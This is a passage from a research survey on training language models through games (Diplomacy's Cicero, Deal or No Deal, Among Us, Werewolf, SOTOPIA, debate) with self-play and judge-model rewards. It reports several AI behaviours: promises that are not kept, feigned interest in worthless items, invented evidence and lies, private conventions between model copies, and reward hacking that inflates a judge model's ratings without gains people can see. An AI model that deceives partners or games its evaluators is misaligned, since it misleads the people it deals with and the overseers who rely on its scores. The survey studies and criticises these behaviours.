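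To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their intended moves before the talks began. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been part of the original plan. Cicero got better results on the board than people did, but it succeeded in only 10.9% of its attempts at persuasion, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other.

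Distrust may explain part of that difference, because these players, unlike those in the online league, knew that they were facing an AI. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players it controlled. Even so, the result fits Cicero's design, since self-play had improved its tactics but not its language, which still imitated human players.

### The dispute over deception

Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. In the news article *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, Cross (2026) accuses Cicero of making promises it never intended to keep and breaking alliances when that helped it.

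Wongkamjan and colleagues found that 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people committed to a move that Cicero then didn't make, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the broken commitments their detector flagged were genuine. Players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people.

These figures don't refute Cross's charge, because the detector compared messages only with moves in the same turn and so could not recognise a betrayed alliance. Cicero's design is more informative. When Cicero told someone its move for the current turn, the message normally reflected the move it was then planning. If a later conversation changed the plan, it could break its word without having lied at the time. For later turns, however, the moves behind its messages came from the model that imitated humans, and nothing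 required Cicero to play them. It could promise a lasting alliance because a human would have done so at that point, without planning to keep or break the promise.

Cicero also did not disclose attacks, because one of its filters blocked messages that gave away harmful information. So it is fair to call Cicero mostly honest about its next move. But a person who relied on its longer-term promises would have been misled, whether or not Cicero can be said to have intended this. Zijlstra thinks Cicero had a good strategic reason not to lie.

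### Language models since Cicero

Brown said in 2025 that he had learned from Cicero how much a larger language model would help. By then general-purpose models were far larger, but he understood that they still did not play Diplomacy very well. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets such models play the full game without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 scored best. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

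The ranking depends on the opponents, who were neither human nor strong, and on the instructions. Forceful instructions to attack more and stop holding its units still raised Devstral-Small's win rate from three games in ten to nine in ten, without any further training. A model that loses at Diplomacy may therefore have the skill but play too cautiously.

Of the two best models, o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 without messages, but the difference nearly vanished when players could talk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. In another experiment, models playing Turkey tried to win over players who all regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But every player they tried to win over was a copy of Mistral-Small, another small model, and people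 might respond differently.

Researchers have since begun to use reinforcement learning to train the model that negotiates. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models that learn the full game this way. The method starts several games from identical conditions and reinforces what the model did in the games that went better than the group's average. Unlike Cicero's dialogue model, these models get a reward that depends partly on what they say. The paper is mainly about interpreting what they learn.

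Other recent work uses Diplomacy to study behaviour. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in messages from people and AI systems, then relates those tactics to success in the game. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a map of ancient China, each with a different historical character. The characters make the players differ on the surface, but all seven share one model's habits, as the copies of DORA did.

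### What a points score leaves out

Diplomacy is closer to ordinary social life than Go or Overcooked, because players have to judge whom to trust and persuade others to take risks for them. The gain from knowing human habits is the result most likely to carry over to other settings. If that knowledge roughly doubled an agent's score even when nobody could speak, it probably matters at least as much in a negotiation or an office.

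The methods that worked may be harder to transfer. Meta's researchers had records of about 125,000 games that included every order, which let them compare what players said with what they did. Their programs could also calculate exactly what any set of orders would do to the board. A couple discussing a divorce leaves no such record, and no program can list everything they might say or do.

The score also doesn't measure most of what people value in each other. A player who finishes with ten centres after keeping every promise gets the same score as one who finishes with ten after betraying three allies, if the other players' totals are the same. In an anonymous league, the player who betrayed allies can join a new game the next day with no loss of reputation. Players also accept that others may lie, whereas a colleague who behaved this way would soon find that nobody wanted to work with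 them.

Researchers could bring some of this into the game by having the same people and agents play a long series under fixed names and letting the players choose whom to play with again. An agent that won by betrayal would run out of partners, and the players' choices would give a second measure alongside the points. Asking the three experts which agent they would like to cooperate with was a small step in that direction, but the experts were judging from records of the moves and had made no promises to anyone.

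## Language models trained against each other in games with a score

Cicero's self-play games contained no messages, so self-play could not improve how it talked. Other researchers have trained language models in games where talking is the main way to win and the rules determine the result. Only two of the studies below had people play against the trained models, and both used the same bargaining game.

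### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole set. The players chat and then separately enter the division they think they have agreed on. If the entries conflict, or the players give up, both get nothing. Their interests partly align, because a player who values only the books can give away the balls without losing points.

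The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. Its messages were fluent, but it gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, with the agent's points as the reward. When two agents learned at the same time, as in version (a) of the proposal, their messages drifted away from human language.

To remedy this, Lewis and colleagues trained only one agent and kept the imitation model fixed as its partner. After every four updates from reinforcement learning, the learner also made one update on the human conversations. They called this self-play, but with a fixed partner it is closer to version (c) of the proposal. They also tried planning, in which the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best average result.

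The table gives average points out of 10, with the agent's score first. Talks without a deal count as zero.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

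Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. The trained agents had learned to repeat the same demand in different words. The imitation model tended to give in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing, as they do in the ultimatum game. The agent that used both methods outscored the people it faced, but only by lowering their score, which was 4.2 points with it and 5.8 with the imitation model.

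The researchers told participants that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to realise that they were not. Some agents also learned, without being programmed to do so, to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

### The same game with three kinds of reward

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. They varied how much each player cared about the other's result. If a player's own items are worth $X$ to them and the partner's items are worth $Y$ to the partner, the player's reward is

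$$R = X + wY$$

With $w=1$ the game is fully cooperative, with $w=0$ it is the original mixed game, and with $w=-1$ it is strictly competitive.

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the conversations that scored above average, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process up to ten times. The main experiments used no human bargaining data and no penalty for departing from human language. To test the results, the researchers paid crowd workers according to the points they earned and collected 1,175 conversations between people and models.

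| Game | Score with a copy | Score with people | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |

Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and 2.5 to 6 with people, and the models' language stayed readable. In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

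These multiples are large mainly because the starting scores were close to zero. Before training, two copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games. They invented items, lost track of their own values and entered proposals that contradicted what they had just agreed. Without training on the game, GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the mixed version and 8.8 in the cooperative one when it played a copy of itself.

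Training apparently taught the model to reach deals more often, but not to get more out of each one. In the mixed game, its scores with people rose over the rounds of training (a correlation of 0.29), but among games that ended in a deal, there was almost no trend (−0.04). After training, only 49% of mixed games with people and 38% of cooperative ones ended in a division where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

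In another experiment, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human conversations that Lewis and colleagues had collected. This brought its score with people to 4.8, close to the score after ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Across these experiments, including one that started from conversations generated by GPT-4, self-play improved scores with people by 6% to 38% at best. Those figures are a better guide to how much self-play helps a model that can already play.

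Self-play failed in the strictly competitive game, although that is the only version in which the minimax guarantee applies. The equilibrium there is of little use because a player can avoid losing by claiming every item. Either the two players' entries conflict and both get zero, or the other player has agreed to take nothing. A sensible opponent therefore has no reason to accept a deal that gives it the lower score.

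The copies settled on a private convention instead of learning to compete. Each entered the share that the *other* player should receive. Two copies that do this still produce matching entries, but their entries conflict with those of a partner who follows the instructions. In early trials with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement, and the model did not improve against GPT-4 either.

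Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the language did not drift in the other versions. Ten rounds may be too few for drift to appear, and a model trained on text from many people may be less prone to it than the small network of 2017. Conversations in the mixed game did become shorter and use fewer different words. But the share of messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%, so the model did not become deceptive as the earlier agents had.

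### Games as training for general reasoning

Other researchers use self-play in games to improve language models' general reasoning. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly, while the defender tries to guess it. A program can determine the result by searching the text for the word.

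The models first imitated games played by GPT-4 and then went through three rounds of self-play. On a set of reasoning tests, the average score of Llama 2, a small open model, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. But imitation combined with ordinary instruction data had already raised it to 51.2, so self-play added 1.4 points. The evaluation used test questions, not human opponents.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models continuously on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation. One model plays both sides and receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The two sides are not equally strong, however. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win may owe more to the role than to good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the reward for each game $G$ and role $p$, and learns from the difference:

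$$A = R - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The first player's average reward is then 0.4 and the second's is −0.4. Subtracting each player's own average makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so training reinforces the harder win more strongly. Without separate averages, the models stopped reasoning before their moves after about 200 training steps and left the reasoning text empty.

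Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7. Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents, whose habits the learner could exploit without becoming a better player.

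Liu and colleagues tested the models on benchmark questions and in games against other models, without human players. Training on poker alone brought the average to 43.4, so little of the improvement depended on negotiation. A better grasp of probabilities would help a negotiator, but these tests don't measure knowledge of people.

SPIRAL used only three games, and writing more by hand is slow, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new ones in *GAMESMITH*. A faulty game could reward the wrong behaviour, so the code that assigns the reward is fixed, and the model supplies only the rules for legal moves, their effects and who has won. A second model then programs the same game from its written description, and the researchers reject the game if the two programs ever produce different results. This produced 26 new games. The researchers then expanded these and the three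 from SPIRAL into 336 variants.

A model plays most of these variants only a few times, so a running average for each would be unreliable. Li and colleagues combine the results of recent plays with a prediction based on the game's features:

$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result of the $K$ other plays of that game and role in the current batch, $m$ is the prediction, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the prediction gets. With $K=\kappa=4$, the average and the prediction count equally, so an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. As $K$ grows, the prediction matters less.

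Qwen3-4B's score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 by imitating games that a larger model had played against itself, and then to 64.9 through its own self-play. Imitation therefore accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. With the amount of data held fixed, models that learned from 23 families of games averaged 63.5, compared with 59.1 for models that learned from 4. The benefit of variety fits Schaul's proposal to train on many narrow games, but the tests covered mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial tracking, and included no human players or measure of social skill.

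### When every game ends the same way

Self-play is harder to sustain when the players can say anything. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained small Qwen models on three games of open conversation. In one, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. In another, the players split a sum of money under hidden constraints. In the third, they negotiate trades of resources they value differently, and whoever ends with the higher total wins.

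When the researchers trained a model on the negotiation with earlier methods, its reward and the length of its games rose as expected, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The copies of the model had settled into games that nearly all ended the same way, which left nothing to learn from. The model learns from the difference between a game's reward and the average reward for that role. If every game is a draw, both are 0. If one role always wins, its average climbs to 1, which equals its reward, so the difference is again 0.

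Their remedy tracks a short-run and a long-run average of the reward. When the two averages are close and the results hardly vary, the method changes the baseline, subtracting the best short-run average so far from the common result and the worst from rare results. Suppose nearly all games are draws and the short-run average has ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. At full strength, a draw counts as −0.4 and a rare win as 1.4, so training pushes the copies away from their routine.

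With this change, the four-billion-parameter model won 32.4% of negotiations on average against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models, compared with 16.8% using SPIRAL's method. But much of the improvement was specific to the training game. In a harder version with random values, again played only against models, it won 15.4%, barely more than the best rival method's 14.5%.

The scoring also limits what a negotiator can learn from this game. Making the game zero-sum gives it a clear winner but removes much of the reason to negotiate. If two players start level and make a trade worth 10 to one and 12 to the other, the player who gained 10 loses, even though both are better off. A model trained this way therefore learns to refuse trades that most people would be glad to make.

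### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

In social-deduction games, players must identify who is secretly working against them. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of the video game Among Us. One of the five players is an impostor, who kills the four crewmates one at a time. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the impostor or finishing their tasks.

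A reward for winning says little about which messages helped. A crewmate may vote correctly and lose because the others voted wrongly, or vote wrongly and still win. The researchers therefore added two signals. To train listening, the program asks each crewmate after every message whom it would vote for, and training raises the probability it gives to the real impostor. To train speaking, the program rewards each message by its effect on what the crewmates believe:

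$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

$B$ is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates assign to the real impostor being the impostor. If three crewmates assign 25%, 30% and 35% before a message and 40%, 50% and 60% after it, the speaker's reward is $1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6$. An impostor in training gets the opposite reward, so it learns to mislead the crewmates.

The untrained model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, won less than 20% of its games as a crewmate. Trained with both the listening and speaking signals, it won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from listening. The speaking reward added relatively little, and models that had learned to judge messages already shared their suspicions without it. When impostors trained specifically to beat them, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

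Private conventions appeared here too. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent in the discussion, so only the impostor spoke and everyone voted it out. This won almost every game against an impostor that didn't know the trick, but it would fail with any crewmate who spoke. The researchers prevented it by always including one crewmate that did not learn. They also had to penalise departures from the original language model, because a weak penalty let the discussions turn into random text within a few rounds. Jiang and colleagues trained models on the hidden-role game Werewolf alongside their work on open conversation.

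The crewmates sometimes invented evidence to get the impostor ejected. The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether the others come to suspect the impostor, not on whether the evidence is true. The main experiments involved no human players, so they can't show whether people would believe the accusations or accept the invented evidence. The method also needs a known correct answer to train on, such as the impostor's identity in Among Us. When two colleagues disagree about who caused a problem, they may never find the correct answer.

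### Advice in place of training

A model can also learn from self-play without changing its parameters. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026) describes a collection of 21 games and a method in which a model plays 30 games against itself, reads the transcripts and writes advice, which is added to its instructions for later games. All the players were models.

The collection's results show that a single game is a poor test of social skill. Among seven models, Qwen3-32B ranked first at Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, and last at Werewolves.

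In three hidden-role games, the advice helped GPT-5-mini on the side that usually lost, such as the werewolves or the spies, but hurt it on the side that usually won. The weaker side won 24% of games without advice, 36% with the first version and 43% with the third. When the stronger side received the advice instead, its win rate fell from 76% to 66% with the first version and 67% with the third. In Werewolves, each side won half its games when it had the first version, so the werewolves won half the time whichever side received it.

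Advice that improved a player's judgement should have helped on both sides. Each game's win rate comes from only 30 plays, and both sides are compared with the same baseline. If the weaker side was unlucky in the baseline games, the advice would look helpful to one side and harmful to the other. The researchers also didn't test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have similar effects.

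Qwen3-32B gained nothing from its own advice in four of six games. Its clearest improvement was in the prisoner's dilemma, where its win rate rose from 13% to 58%. In that game, a player who always defects never scores less than its partner, so the higher win rate may only mean that the model learned to defect.

### Persuasion as a formal game

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, an economic theory of how someone can influence a decision by choosing what information to reveal. A *sender* commits in advance to a rule for releasing information, and a *receiver* who knows the rule updates their beliefs and acts.

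Suppose 30% of a dealer's cars are sound, and buyers buy only if the chance that a car is sound is at least 50%. With no information, nobody buys, and with a perfect inspection, the dealer sells only the 30% that are sound. The dealer sells the most with an inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven of the faulty ones. Then 60% of the cars pass, half of those are sound, and buyers take them all. This is twice as many sales as with a perfect inspection, and the dealer hasn't deceived the buyers, because they know how lenient the inspection is.

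Cheng and You turned this into a training environment in which one language model, the sender, tried to move another, the receiver, towards supporting claims taken from online debates. The receiver stated its position on a seven-point scale, and the sender's reward was how far that position moved in the claim's favour. Only the sender was trained, so this is version (c) of the proposal and not self-play. The setup also departs from the theory, because the sender writes a message without committing to a rule that the receiver knows.

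After training, a Llama model with three billion parameters moved its training partner, a larger Llama model, by 0.38 points over three rounds of conversation, up from 0.21 before. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, achieved 1.27 with no training on the task. The small model's gains carried over to models it had not trained with. Its effect on a Mistral model rose from 1.34 to 1.67, so it had learned more than its training partner's weaknesses.

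The choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the same sender moved the Mistral model more than six times as far as the Llama model. The study can't show which model responds more like a person, because no model tried to persuade its 45 human participants. They read transcripts and judged whether the receiver's decisions were reasonable.

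## Open-ended conversation, where a judge must stand in for a winner

Cheng and You could base their reward on a number that the receiver stated, but most conversations end without one. Suppose Anna and Ben have quarrelled because Ben never repaid a loan. Anna wants her money, and Ben wants to keep the friendship. To train a system on this conversation, a developer has to decide what counts as doing well and who will measure it.

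The simplest way to score a conversation is to give each side a goal and check whether it reached it. If Anna's goal is to get Ben to name a date for repayment, this check shows whether he named one but ignores what she did to make him. A judge model can read the whole conversation and rate the friendship as well, though the reward is then only as good as the judge. A developer who has no stronger model can let the system rate itself. In debate, another option, two copies argue against each other and a judge picks the winner, so every exchange ends with a result, as a game does.

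### Seven scales for one conversation

Several research groups have trained models on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 90 simulated social scenarios and 40 characters with their own personalities, jobs and secrets. In each conversation, two characters know the situation but not each other's goals. For instance, one wants to sell a chair for $90 and the other wants to buy it for $80. They speak, gesture or act, all in text, until one leaves or they reach 20 turns. GPT-4 then rates each character on seven scales.

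| Scale | Range | What it measures | Correlation between GPT-4's and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character reached its goal | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money and other gains, short-term and long-term | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 |
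| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away what it wanted to hide | 0.22 |

The correlations come from 200 conversations that people also rated, and they apply to characters played by models. GPT-4's ratings correlated fairly well with people's for goals but poorly for secrets. GPT-4 was also often more lenient than people about secrets and social rules, so a system in training could break some rules without losing points.

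Even with a correlation of 0.71, if the relationship is linear, conversations that GPT-4 rates one standard deviation above average will on average be only 0.71 standard deviations above average in people's ratings. This holds only for the kinds of conversation in the sample, and training can lead to new kinds that the judge overrates.

Zhou and colleagues also had people play characters in 20 of the hardest scenarios, without telling them whether their partner was a person or GPT-4. People averaged 5.95 for goal completion when they talked to GPT-4 and 6.15 when they talked to each other. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with people. As a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened at $454, so any further bargaining pushed the price above its target. A person in the same role opened at $400. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the later studies that trained models in SOTOPIA used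 only other models as conversation partners.

### How much of the improvement people could see

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model first imitated conversations in which GPT-4 played both characters. Then copies of the model talked to each other, GPT-4 rated how well each had reached its goal, and the researchers trained the model on its best-rated conversations.

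Across all 90 scenarios, the model's average goal rating rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after imitation, then to 7.62 after practice with copies of itself, which equalled GPT-4's average. But imitation accounted for 2.20 of the 2.55 points gained, and practice without imitation raised the rating only to 5.83.

A single rating at the end doesn't show which remarks helped. It may also give too little credit to remarks that build trust without directly advancing the goal. To address both problems, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, read each finished conversation and give every remark a share of the credit between 0 and 1. The reward for remark $t$ on one scale is

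$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the final rating and $A_t$ is the remark's share. Suppose Anna ends with a rating of 8. If her offer to accept instalments has a share of 0.9, it earns 7.2, while a sarcastic aside with a share of 0.1 earns 0.8. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so several remarks can each earn nearly full credit. The researchers did this for goals, relationship and knowledge, put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a reward model to predict the result from the conversation up to that point, so that it could score new remarks during training.

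On the hard scenarios, training improved on imitation only when GPT-4o saw the rest of the conversation before assigning credit. With that hindsight, the trained model reached a goal rating of 7.81, compared with 6.76 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o. Without it, the trained model reached 6.69. A judge that sees only the beginning of a conversation can't know whether a remark that sounds clever will provoke the other person three turns later.

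Training on the relationship reward alone produced a goal rating of 7.24, almost the same as the 7.21 from training on the goal reward alone. Being pleasant may really help people get what they want, but the judge may also give higher goal ratings when a conversation sounds warm.

Both research groups had people rate conversations from the hard scenarios for goal completion.

| Study | Model | Judge's rating | People's rating | Difference |
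|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, without training on the task | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | Best trained model | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained with the SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained on the goal reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained on all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 was the judge and rated the trained model almost as highly as itself, while people rated the trained model nearly a point below GPT-4. Part of the improvement was real, since people rated the trained model about two points higher than the untrained one on both believability and relationship. But the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew as training went on.

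Yu and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from reward hacking, because the gains held up with five partner models, five judge models and human raters. But between the first and last of the study's three models, people's ratings rose by only 0.48 points, while the judge's rose by 0.97. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the judge's rating by 0.60 and people's by only 0.09. About half of the total gain, and most of what the extra rewards added, therefore appeared only in the judge's ratings.

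### One model in every role

Jiang and colleagues' method, OMAR ("One Model, All Roles"), comes closer to AlphaGo's self-play because the model learns from both sides of every conversation as it happens. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate existing conversations. They then took about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations, kept at most the first two rounds of each, and had the model continue as both participants for up to five turns each. In each round, the participants write at the same time and see each other's words only in the next round, which the researchers acknowledge is unlike real turn-taking.

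At the end of the conversation, GPT-5 rates each participant on the seven scales, and the combined rating is that participant's reward. OMAR then has to divide the reward among the conversation's *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Treating the conversation as one long string of tokens made training unstable, so OMAR assigns credit in two stages.

The first stage works by turns. During training, the method predicts each participant's final reward and updates the prediction after every turn. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the prediction at turn $t$, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end. In simplified form, the turn's credit is

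$$A_t = \delta_t + c\,\delta_{t+1} + c^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1, so later changes count for less. In the second stage, the method treats this credit as a reward at the end of the turn and divides it among the turn's tokens in the same way.

Suppose Ben apologises, which raises his predicted reward by 2. He then makes a tactless joke, which lowers it by 1, and finally offers to repay the loan, which raises it by 3. With $c = 0.9$, the joke's credit is $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 1.7$. Training therefore makes such jokes more likely, because the conversation ended well despite the joke.

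Jiang and colleagues found that this kind of error leads to severe reward hacking. Their models repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages, and still got credit if the conversation ended well. To counter this, the researchers used the supervised start and had GPT-5 check that each turn was natural and reasonably well thought out. A turn that failed could earn no positive reward. They also stopped early when too many turns failed or the model's output became increasingly random. Without these measures, training easily collapsed and produced little of value.

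Progress was also difficult to measure. When a buyer and a seller want different prices, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the average rating in self-play may stay flat however skilled the model becomes. The researchers therefore had the trained model hold 100 conversations with the original Qwen model. The trained model received moderately higher ratings than the original, and it also did better than the model from Yu and colleagues did in the same test. The gaps were larger on five scales not used in training, including empathy and willingness to compromise.

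GPT-5 supplied both the rewards and all of these ratings, and no people rated the conversations. New scales are a weak check when the judge stays the same, because any style that GPT-5 overrates could raise scores on all the scales. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because the trained model had first imitated good conversations and the original had not.

In one conversation, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily. The model, playing Alex, proposes fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues present this as an example of cooperation that emerged between characters with competing goals. But Alex never has to keep the promise, because the simulation ends before tomorrow. If the judge gives credit for such promises, training will produce more of them, whether or not the model would keep them.

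The researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model on Werewolf, where the rules determine the winner. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and the others 0, with a reduced reward for players voted out early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. This result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, although GPT-5 still filtered the turns during training. It shows that the model got better at deceiving other models, but not whether people would have believed the same lies.

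Werewolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those who were eliminated. Being exposed usually gets a werewolf eliminated, so this difference is weak evidence of what was learned in training, though the researchers take it as a sign that social intelligence wins games.

### Models that rate themselves

Using GPT-5 as the judge limits self-play to developers with access to a model stronger than the one they are training, and the strongest models have no such judge. Some researchers therefore let a model supply part or all of its own reward. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, one model plays both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which carries them out. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver is trained to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it.

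The Challenger's requests got harder. After 1,500 rounds, it asked for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters, and the Solver replied that this was close to impossible. But some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whatever the question.

To fix this, the researchers had a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point checklist, which included whether the request was clear and whether the user would probably like the answer. Both players receive these points, so the Challenger now gains by asking sensible questions, and the game is no longer zero-sum. This change let the researchers continue training more or less indefinitely.

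GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Because ties are possible, the original would win about a third of the time against itself. The self-taught model won 40.6% of comparisons, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Adding self-play after training on those instructions raised the figure to 43.1%. Performance improved most on open-ended conversational requests but fell on a set of requests similar to those chatbot users make, perhaps because the Challenger's questions were too orderly.

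*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the self-judge information that the Solver has to search for. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it, such as writing a summary or a plan. The Solver sees the task but not the article. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same article, lists criteria for a good answer and uses them to grade the Solver's answer.

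Unlike in Language Self-Play, the Challenger gains nothing by asking for the impossible. If the Solver meets a fraction $g$ of the criteria on average, the reward for the task's difficulty is

$$1 - 2\left|g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

This value is 1 when the Solver meets half of the criteria, 0.2 when it meets nine-tenths, and zero when it meets all or none. Keeping the tasks near the halfway point mattered. When the researchers stopped training the Challenger after the first of three rounds, the Solver gained 0.8 points on a set of open-ended tests over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both kept learning.

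The average scores of three small models rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points over all three rounds. Two of the models finished with higher scores than they reached when trained on about 9,000 curated tasks, and the third finished slightly lower. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not the judge in training, did the final grading.

Self-rating still needed protection against reward hacking. Without a check that each task concerned its article, the Challenger drifted to generic tasks, and one model's final score was 37.4 instead of 43.1, just below where it had started. Without a penalty for length, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge gave them higher scores, and the final score was 32.8. The quality of the criteria mattered more than the quality of the grading. A smaller model could grade almost as well, but when it wrote the criteria, it left out facts from the article, so any answer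 on the right topic could pass.

These results are encouraging for research and writing tasks, where a judge can use an article to determine what a good answer should contain. In Anna and Ben's conversation, the equivalent would be something like Anna's account of which remarks hurt her and which helped. If a model has to invent that account, it is grading the conversation against its own guess about people, and self-play can't correct that guess.

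### Debate as a way to create a winner

Debate helps the judge by adding a second model that has a reason to point out the first one's mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model read the story and defended different answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on human judgments of earlier debates, saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the debater's answer at the end of the debate.

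After self-play, the debater won 67% of its rounds against other versions from training, up from 31% for the version that had only imitated earlier debates. The judge also became four percentage points more accurate at picking the right answer, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for that. Another model, trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

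After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the lone persuader quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's success also carried over better to another judge, GPT-4o. Across training checkpoints, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for lone persuaders. Having an opponent therefore seems to have discouraged tricks that worked on only one judge. However, the debaters' rebuttals had little effect on the judge's decisions, and the benefit came mostly from the judge seeing the evidence for both sides.

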